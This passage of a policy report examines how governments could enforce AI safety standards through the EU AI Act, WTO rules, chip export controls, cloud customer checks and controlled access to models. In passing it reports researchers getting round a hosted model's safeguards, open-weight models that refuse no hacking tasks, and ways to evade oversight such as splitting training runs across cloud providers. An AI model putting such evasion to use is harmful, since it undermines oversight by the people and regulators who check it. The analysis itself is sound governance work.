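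The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model and order changes, according to Yicai. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict market access and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a developer's turnover, whichever is higher. In September a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" it could withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

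So far the AI Office, the part of the Commission in charge of these rules, has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their agents' break-ins, but the Office found them insufficient, according to the Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

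*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing their replies. The Act exempts research, which adds to the doubts about whether the Act covers models still in testing and gives the companies a serious defence.

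Four months without a fine is not unusual for a new law. The EU's data-protection law took effect in May 2018, and the first large fine, €50 million against Google, came the following January. The lack of staff is more worrying. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Benifei, the Parliament's negotiator, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, Yicai reported.

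The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, kept the start date for these powers. But it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. One reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. A forum could face the same problem if governments made its standards compulsory before it had written them. The delay also gives developers some reason to expect that the EU will postpone other duties if industry objects strongly enough.

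### Complying everywhere, making a European version or staying away

A developer facing a European rule can follow it worldwide, follow it only in Europe, or keep its product off the European market. Companies tend to follow a rule everywhere when making two versions would be expensive. After the EU required a common charging port, Apple put USB-C on every new iPhone it launched from 2023. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this influence the Brussels effect. Trager and colleagues cite the EU's data-protection law as the clearest example, saying that Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted EU privacy policy to keep access to Europe. Microsoft did extend the law's main rights to consumers worldwide. But Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company's terms to those of its American parent, so the law no longer covered them.

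Some of the AI Act's duties are hard to confine to Europe. When OpenAI or Anthropic tests a model for dangerous abilities under the code of practice, it tests the same weights it uses to serve customers in Brazil. Protecting only the European copy of those weights from theft would make little sense, because thieves could steal an American copy instead.

Companies can vary the features around a model by country more easily than the model itself. Since March 2024 Apple has let iPhone users in the EU install apps from rival stores, as EU competition rules require, but it still blocks those stores in most other countries. Meta launched its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025 with text only, though Americans could already use it to make images.

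Google left the EU out when it opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023, and released it there two months later, after talks with Ireland's data-protection regulator. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks that spring, until it met the Italian regulator's demands. Meta went further with the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models, whose licences gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. The weights were public, so the licence was the only barrier to using these models in the EU.

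These disputes mostly concerned data protection, and most of the absences were short. Leaving Europe for good is expensive. If a developer makes $4 billion a year in profit there, a fifth of its total, it should leave only if complying costs more than that. But if a European check takes a month, delaying a model's release costs the developer about $0.3 billion if it delays only in Europe and $1.7 billion if it delays everywhere. It would therefore probably release the model elsewhere first, and Europe's check would do little to slow the model's spread. The developer would have a much stronger reason to wait if the check were required by a group of countries that together made up most of its market.

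### How trade law could give a forum's text legal effect

The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade already requires members to base compulsory technical rules for products on "relevant international standards" where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the rule's purpose. If a rule follows such a standard and pursues a legitimate aim such as safety, WTO judges presume that it does not restrict trade unnecessarily unless a complaining country proves otherwise.

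A dispute about sardines shows how much this can matter. An EU regulation reserved the name for one European species, so Peruvian producers could not use it. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN food body, let sellers call related species sardines if the label also gave their origin or type. The Codex standard was voluntary, but in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have used it as a basis for its regulation, which the EU then changed.

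A forum's text on AI could gain legal effect in the same way, without any country ratifying it. A government that adopted the forum's tests would be safer from a trade complaint, and one that wrote very different tests might have to defend them. A country with no AI rules would not have to adopt any, because the agreement does not require countries to regulate.

The forum would have to be open to every WTO member for its standards to qualify as international standards. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to recognise a definition of "dolphin-safe" as an international standard because countries could join the group behind it only by invitation. A text written by a few allies would probably fail for the same reason.

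The agreement covers only goods, but most people use language models as a service. It could apply to a robot or a car with a model inside. Services fall under a separate WTO agreement, which has a weaker duty to take account of international standards. A forum's standards would therefore have less legal effect on a hosted model than on a physical product containing the same model.

Refusing products because of the country they come from is legally riskier than applying the same test to every product. Trager and colleagues argue that their scheme could comply with WTO rules. WTO judges would weigh how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade, and would ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. They might well see testing the model itself as such an alternative.

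The United States once had a similar scheme for shrimp, banning imports from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against how the United States ran the scheme, partly because it demanded essentially the same programme from every country and turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats had used nets that let turtles escape. The United States then began to accept different programmes that were equally effective, and individual shipments of shrimp caught with such nets. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme. An AI organisation could likewise accept different laws with the same effect and let a careful developer in an uncertified country qualify on its own. That would be fairer to the developer but would weaken the pressure on its government.

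Enforcement of WTO law has weakened since then. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that loses a dispute can now stall the ruling by appealing it. The EU, China, Japan and several dozen other members have agreed on a substitute appeals process for disputes among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

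## Withholding chips, cloud computing and access to models

Countries can exert leverage by withholding what others need, as well as by restricting access to a large market. AI developers and users depend on advanced chips and leading models, which few countries supply. The United States controls much of the supply of both, so most of this leverage lies with a government that opposes a forum. The EU and the middle powers could begin restricting market access without the United States.

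### Why chips are easier to control than software

The American company Nvidia designs most of the best chips for training and running large models. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three firms in South Korea and the United States make most of the fast memory that sits beside the chips.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip industry with the nuclear industry. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, whereas many of the steps in making an AI chip are each carried out by only one to three companies. The most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so a rule about them would not affect phones or cars.

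Chips, unlike model weights, have to be made in a factory, and training a leading model takes many of them. GPT-4 needed about 25,000 in 2023, and a leading model may need millions by 2030, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*.

Serving a model to the public takes many chips too. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each word fragment needs about 200 billion operations to produce one. If 100 million people each generate 20,000 fragments a day, and each chip manages 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the developer needs about 46,000 chips. A criminal gang needs only a server or two to run a stolen copy for itself. Withholding chips can therefore limit how many customers a developer serves and how capable its next model is, but it does little to stop a small group from using a dangerous model it already has.

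### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes two institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that do not accept its safeguards. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance and help members share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

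To receive chips, a state would have to regulate its frontier developers in line with the agency's standards. These could include risk assessments before large training runs, protection of weights against theft, and independent tests before release. The state would also have to let the agency monitor compliance and keep track of its advanced chips. Each chip would have an identity number, and sellers would report every transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

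A state that refused to comply would keep its old chips but could not buy new ones in bulk. If chip performance doubles every two years, a rival that kept replacing its chips would, after four years, have four times as much computing power from the same number of chips. The state could stop falling behind at any time by complying. This would put pressure on a government that will not pass a safety law, but the loss builds up too slowly to do much to stop a developer that plans to release a dangerous model next week.

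The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed needs many large markets to take part. Belfield's scheme needs only the main producers, which he lists as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but it can hardly work without the United States. The Netherlands, which signed the Call, could in theory attach safety conditions to ASML's machines, but these would apply mainly to factories in friendly countries and to the United States' most important suppliers.

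Belfield accepts that the agreement could draw the same charge of unfairness that India made against the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He responds that the agency should promote access as well as safety, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. The IAEA has 178 members despite its intrusive inspections. The comparison is encouraging, but the IAEA gained its members over more than six decades, and an AI agency would have to show results much sooner.

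### How Washington has used its control over chips

The United States has barred sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule extending the controls to most of the world. About 18 close allies could buy freely, and most others faced a cap, which they could double by agreeing on security measures with Washington. The rule was the closest any government has come to Belfield's agreement, though the United States alone would have set the terms. The Trump administration repealed it in May 2025, before most of it had taken effect.

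The Trump administration has changed its policy towards China several times. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier limits. Nvidia sold none in China during its next full quarter, and its H20 sales fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. That summer the administration agreed to let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent. A rule the following month limited exports to China to half the volume sold to American customers. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

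None of these decisions depended on how Chinese developers tested their models. When the United States refused to sell, careful developers got no more chips than careless ones, and when it agreed to sell, it asked for money, not better testing. Withholding chips can change how developers behave only if complying restores their access. Belfield points out that his agreement would give China a way to regain access, but he thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. For chips to influence Chinese safety rules, Washington would have to be willing to sell its main rival its best chips in return for better testing, and neither administration offered that.

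The threat is more believable where the supplier wants to sell. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Meeting a forum's standard could be another such requirement. However, in July 2025 the White House created an American AI Exports Program to sell complete AI packages abroad and reduce dependence on technology from America's adversaries. The administration has a reason to keep its conditions light because it wants to win customers before China does.

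### Smuggling and where the chips are

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure. Belfield had described smuggling as relatively small, but this many chips would defeat a rule meant to stop every model above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At the speed assumed earlier in the cost of a training run, 140,000 chips working together could reach that threshold in about two days. They would not defeat a rule meant to slow the largest training runs, because they would need more than a century for the 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations that Belfield thinks a leading model could take by 2030.

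Belfield suggests finding diverted chips by measuring how long each one takes to answer a coded question. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the computer that sent the question. A chip 8,000 kilometres away would need at least about 80 milliseconds. Belfield's figure for the extra delay, a few microseconds, is far too low, which makes the method more practical than he suggests. The owner can delay an answer but can't speed it up without extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in a closer computer, so the chip has to protect its key well.

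The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check. Nvidia said that December that it had built optional software for this. But a location check only reveals that a chip is missing. Belfield also describes chips that need a regularly renewed certificate to keep working, which would let the supplier disable them from abroad. If several governments each held part of the signing key, none could renew a certificate alone, but one might still be able to stop the chips by refusing to sign. A forum would have to decide how many signatures to require.

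Buyers may reject chips with such features. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. A remote switch would increase a forum's leverage over the countries that accepted it but would also give them a stronger reason to buy elsewhere.

### Chinese production and the motive to end dependence

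China is still a long way from replacing Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the memory available for Nvidia's chips with that for chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker. It expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte in 2026, and Epoch expects this to rise to nine times in 2028. Nvidia's advantage in total computing power is therefore a little over 200 to 1 in 2026 and about 100 to 1 in 2028, so China is catching up much more slowly in computing power than in memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. But Chinese developers can also use imported chips and rent computing power abroad.

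Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Still, Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. In 2025, a Huawei executive said that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American limits. Judging by the production figures, he was wrong about volume, but developers have made good use of the chips they have, and the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones.

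A supplier has leverage over a customer that depends on it, but the customer then has a reason to become less dependent. Suppose a country would lose $50 billion if its supplier cut it off, and making its own chips would cost an extra $10 billion a year. Making them becomes worthwhile once the country puts the yearly chance of a cut-off above 20 per cent. Each time the supplier carries out a threat, that estimate rises, both in the target country and in others.

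Countries can take a long time to escape dependence on a foreign supplier. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China held back exports to Japan of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Japan financed a mine in Australia and, over the following decade, cut China's share of its supply from about 90 per cent to about 60. Rare earths still gave China leverage fifteen years later. After Beijing announced new export limits in October 2025, China and the United States reached a truce, under which Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Chips may likewise give the United States leverage for many years, but a forum that relied on them would have to expect retaliation.

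### Checking who rents computing power

A developer that can't buy chips may be able to rent them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that no customer caps apply to remote use, even of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. The cloud companies do not publish how much compute Chinese customers rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot enforce its existing chip rules without something like a "know your customer" scheme.

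Cloud companies would have duties like those banks already have. They would have to find out who a customer is and who ultimately owns it, report unusually large rentals, and refuse customers on a list. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version that would have made American providers verify foreign customers and report some large training runs. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the department control remote access as it controls exports.

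Customers could try to hide a large training run by splitting it among cloud providers. With 10,000 chips, reaching the EU's threshold takes about 29 days. A developer could train for ten days with one provider, save the weights, and continue with two others under different company names. Each provider would see only about a third of the work. Regulators would need a shared register to link the rentals, and other countries would have to take part, because a customer refused in Virginia might rent the same kind of chip in Malaysia. Chip exporters could help by selling only to cloud companies that checked their customers. A forum could write the common identity rules and keep the register. The register would need to record who rented how much, but not what they computed.

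Renting out chips gives a supplier faster leverage than selling them. A cloud company can end a contract the same day, whereas an ordinary exported chip keeps working for years. This is one reason many governments want their own data centres.

### Access to models as a reward

Developers sometimes release a model in stages, giving it to selected organisations first and to more people later. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that could use it to repair important systems. The model had already found thousands of vulnerabilities by then, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Splits Its Most Powerful Model Into Public and Restricted Tiers*. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*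 reports that the programme covered about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries by early June.

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions: Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with strong safeguards, for the public. Three days later the US government ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, which began the 18-day shutdown.

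G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the following week and discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to diplomatic sources cited in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). The partners could be countries or companies. No European bank had Mythos yet, and the EU wanted access to study its implications. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* adds that G7 countries could use such models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China.

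The leaders promised closer cooperation in a joint statement, though the G7 has no formal powers, as B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) notes. The conservative outlet Human Events reported in *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) that the administration would refuse G7 allies access. Two weeks after the summit, Washington lifted the ban for everyone, which removed the immediate need for an exemption.

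A forum could turn the idea into an incentive by defining a trusted partner as a country that tests models, protects weights and reports incidents. Access would be an attractive reward because the developer can withdraw it and each new model renews its value. But that value may not last long. The June order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. This means the shutdown kept nobody from finding those particular flaws, though it does not mean that Kimi is as capable as Mythos. If competitors match a model within six months, early access to it gives a country at most a six-month advantage.

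Refusing access can also make everyone less safe. A hospital in an excluded country may run the same software as one in Canada, and criminals who break into its computers can use them to attack the Canadian hospital. A forum could avoid much of this harm by sharing software fixes with every country and reserving only the model for members.

### Who decides on access

In April Anthropic chose its own partners. On 2 June Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to set up a voluntary scheme. Developers would share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* explains that developers and the government would choose those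 partners together.

The export order came ten days later. On 26 June, according to GovConWire, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again but did not specify how many. Capacity (2026) put the number at about 100 American agencies and companies. The government's first approved list was therefore about half as long as Anthropic's and left out the company's foreign partners.

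On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations vetted by the government. The company did so at Washington's request and said the restriction should not become the long-term default (RANE, 2026). The administration allowed a broad launch on 8 July. Later that month, two people told CNBC that officials were now dictating who could use the newest models, but a White House official denied that the government approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

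These events are the clearest case so far of leverage over a model's release. The order took two models off the market within hours, and a rival developer changed its plans two weeks later. No voluntary pledge has done as much, and neither had the EU by early December. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says Washington made a public example of Anthropic.

But the government published no test that a developer could pass or fail. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the government finished its framework in August and kept it secret. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, warns that a president could give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. Both the think tank and Anthropic accept that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but they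 want Congress to set the procedure. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that volatile US policy undercuts safety and governance worldwide.

A forum can influence the terms of access to chips and models without owning either. Exporting governments, not the IAEA, decide which countries may buy a reactor, but they have agreed to take the agency's safeguards into account. For AI, the United States would have to accept a similar limit on its discretion, for instance by publishing its criteria, giving notice before cutting off a certified country, and treating all certified countries alike.

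*The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) argues that the June order damaged the administration's plan to export American AI, because other countries already wanted to depend less on American AI. A dependable promise of access would reassure those countries, which would also benefit the United States. But the US government has just discovered how quickly it can stop a release, and it may not want to give up that freedom.

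AI companies cannot guarantee access on the government's behalf. Even if Anthropic had signed a contract guaranteeing access to every country that met a forum's standard, a bank in one of those countries would still have lost both models under the government's order on 12 June. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warns that such an order can apply even to a foreign employee who uses a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools.

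Belfield's more ambitious answer is for the United States and its allies to train frontier models in a joint project with companies. Allies that helped pay for the project could demand a vote on who used the results, though countries outside it would have no more say than before.

Governments without a share in the models can bargain as customers. Axios reported that governments at Evian talked of "tech sovereignty" but knew they could not rely on homegrown AI alone. Since most users of the leading American platforms live abroad, a large group of countries could offer long contracts in return for published criteria for withholding access and a notice period. Washington could agree to this without joining a forum, and it would be a smaller concession than letting a forum decide who gets access.

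## Models whose weights anyone can download

The American order of June 2026 took Claude Fable 5 off the market within hours because all its users depended on machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. No government could do the same to Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, posted the weights on 4 November 2026. Even if the company closed, anyone who had downloaded them could keep using the model.

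A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the control it would have over a hosted model, including the ability to repair a safeguard after someone gets around it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute. The main safeguard that remains is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which users can undo. The developer can later publish a safer version, but nobody has to download it, and a criminal would keep the old one.

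Open-weight models often have few safeguards to remove. AISI met few refusals when it tested recent ones on hacking. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the cyber or biology tasks set by SaferAI, a French non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A standard for open-weight models therefore has to deal mainly with what a model can do, because its refusals may be missing or may not last.

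### How far behind the open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. He took each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and looked up the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

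Other measures give longer gaps. In May, Epoch AI found that open models had been an average of four months behind since January on its index of general ability. For hacking, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The July estimate was four months for short tasks that each test one skill, and seven months for simulated company networks, which a model has to attack in many steps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap for the later GLM-5.3.

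The measured lag also depends on the test. According to its summary, *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public but by eight to ten months when they were private. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. To estimate how soon a model with a particular ability would become downloadable, a forum would need private tests of that ability.

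### What a delay is worth

If a standard makes hosted services restrict a dangerous ability but does not cover published models, it works roughly until open models gain that ability. Until then, defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair software flaws. Suppose that a new hacking ability appears in a closed model in January and in an open one in June, but hospitals need until September to install the repairs. Attackers would have the advantage for three months. A rule that delayed the open model's publication by three months would remove that advantage, but only if every developer able to publish such a model obeyed.

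A rule against releasing the weights of dangerous models delays their spread only until the first developer outside the rule publishes. Suppose three developers could release equally dangerous models after five, six and eleven months. A rule that binds only the first developer delays the first release by one month. Binding the first two delays it by six months, and binding only the last two doesn't delay it at all.

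The first developer to release weights at a given level of ability is now usually Chinese. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 84 days ahead of Ergo, the best American open-weight model. If Chinese developers had released nothing, the best downloadable model would have been about three months behind, whereas withholding only the American models would not have changed it. A forum without China can still make closed models safer, but it can do little about how soon downloadable models match them.

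A standard could even shorten the gap between closed and open models. If only closed developers had to wait a month for tests, defenders would lose up to a month of their head start, although open developers who train on closed models' answers would slow down too. Letting defenders use a closed model before its general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, lengthens their head start.

Delay helps less against other dangers. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes years. If a model made it much easier to produce a pathogen, a five-month delay would barely help. A standard would have to keep that ability out of published models altogether.

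### What a standard could still bind

Governments and companies can act at six points before or after publication, though some users escape at each of them.

| Where a rule applies | Who could enforce it | What would leak |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to publish | The government of the developer's country | Models from countries without the rule; stolen weights |
| Training data | The same government, if its auditors can see the data | Users can teach the model the missing material |
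| Tests on altered versions before release | A testing institute, backed by a regulator that can stop publication | Abilities that testers miss or that better tools bring out later |
| Sites that host downloads | The government of the site's country; payment companies | Other sites, file-sharing networks and private copies |
| Cloud companies that sell access to the model | Regulators where these companies operate or sell | Users who rent machines and load the model themselves |
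| Large business users | Their regulators, insurers and customers; the developer, through its licence | Criminals and small users whom nobody inspects |

The decision to publish the weights matters most, because until then nobody outside the company has a copy. Z.ai showed in August 2026 that a developer can at least postpone publication. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). It published them two weeks later. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

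Z.ai said it had protected the model by screening risky requests, monitoring its work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy. The delay gave the company's trusted partners a two-week head start but probably made little difference to what criminals could download afterward. No rule required Z.ai to wait or specified when it could stop. The US government debated a ban over the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

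Tests before release should cover the versions of a model that users are likely to make. A tester would remove the model's refusals, train it further on the dangerous subject and then measure what it could do. This requires the weights, which the developer would have to hand over in confidence. The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, after the company had launched it as a hosted service on 16 July. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reported that the institutes found the model well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not block offensive cyber tasks. Moonshot released the weights as planned. A standard could turn the eleven days between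 16 and 27 July into a fixed testing period and give a regulator the power to extend it.

Hosting sites are easier to regulate than their millions of users. Hugging Face, the largest, is an American company, and Alibaba runs a Chinese counterpart called ModelScope. Both could require a summary of test results before listing a model above a capability threshold, and could remove copies advertised as having no safeguards. This would deter casual users but not determined ones. In 2023 someone put Meta's first LLaMA model on a file-sharing network about a week after the company began giving it to approved researchers. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image-generating models, banned models made to depict real people after pressure from payment companies. By July, users had posted more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The two largest sites would therefore need the same rule, which would require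 the United States and China to cooperate.

Commercial hosts handle a great deal of ordinary use. The American company Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion word fragments a day, according to SemiAnalysis. Customers use these hosts partly because the models are so big. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so even a version compressed to half a byte per weight takes up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. A regulator could make hosts screen requests and report incidents, which would give their customers back much of the protection lost when the weights were published. But anyone can rent two eight-chip servers for $32 an hour, at $2 per chip, and run the model without a filter.

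Licences give developers some control over businesses that use their models. Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The licence of an earlier model, Kimi K2, required products with more than 100 million monthly users to display the model's name. A developer could also require large businesses to keep certain safeguards, but it would have to sue those that didn't. It has much less reason to sue over a missing filter than over unpaid fees.

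### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit the model itself. Before the open release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training, so as not to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

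| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The full training raised the score by 57.2 points, and the cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model was still more than twice as successful as its predecessor. Hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading code, noticing mistakes and trying again after a failure, and Moonshot had trained the model hard on those. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also explains that K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training. Leaving material out of the new training therefore could not erase what K3 had already learned.

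The cuts seem to have done Moonshot little harm. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7 per cent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. If a rule required such cuts, a developer would gain little by ignoring it, so even a modest penalty might be enough to deter violations. The Chinese government would be the obvious authority to impose one.

Moonshot had kept its promise by its own test, because DeepSeek's model was already better at hacking. AISI got a different result in December, using three new simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Kimi as the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi completed the whole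 attack on one network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That is too few attempts to say which is better, and neither model completed the hardest network. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi refused no requests and that each successful attack cost about $42.

Both results can be right. Moonshot tested whether the model could exploit software flaws, but attacking a network also takes planning over many steps, which general training improves. The model would have met a standard that limited only its ability to exploit software flaws, even though it went beyond earlier models at attacking networks.

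Removing material may work better where the danger lies in specialised knowledge. In 2025 researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, AISI and other institutions removed texts relevant to biological weapons from all the training data for several small models. Later training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text largely failed to teach the models the subject, and the filtering did not measurably reduce their other abilities. The models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a request. The experiment suggests that a rule about training data should apply from the start of training and cover biology first, although nobody knows whether the result holds for models hundreds of times larger.

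### The case for open release

Supporters of open release can accept all of this, but they argue that the benefits are large and that restrictions would mostly hurt honest users. Researchers can examine an open model's internal workings, including for safety, and AISI's own transparency team relies on access to weights. Companies can keep their data on their own machines and build on a model that its developer cannot change or withdraw. Competition also lowers prices. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost AISI $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

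Mozilla gives examples of how people use open models: a Māori broadcaster builds speech models for a language with no commercial market, East African farmers diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal, and a Swiss public consortium has published a national model with its data and training code. These are good arguments against a rule for all open models, but weaker ones against a rule for only the few most capable, because a model that fits on a farmer's phone would be far below any sensible threshold.

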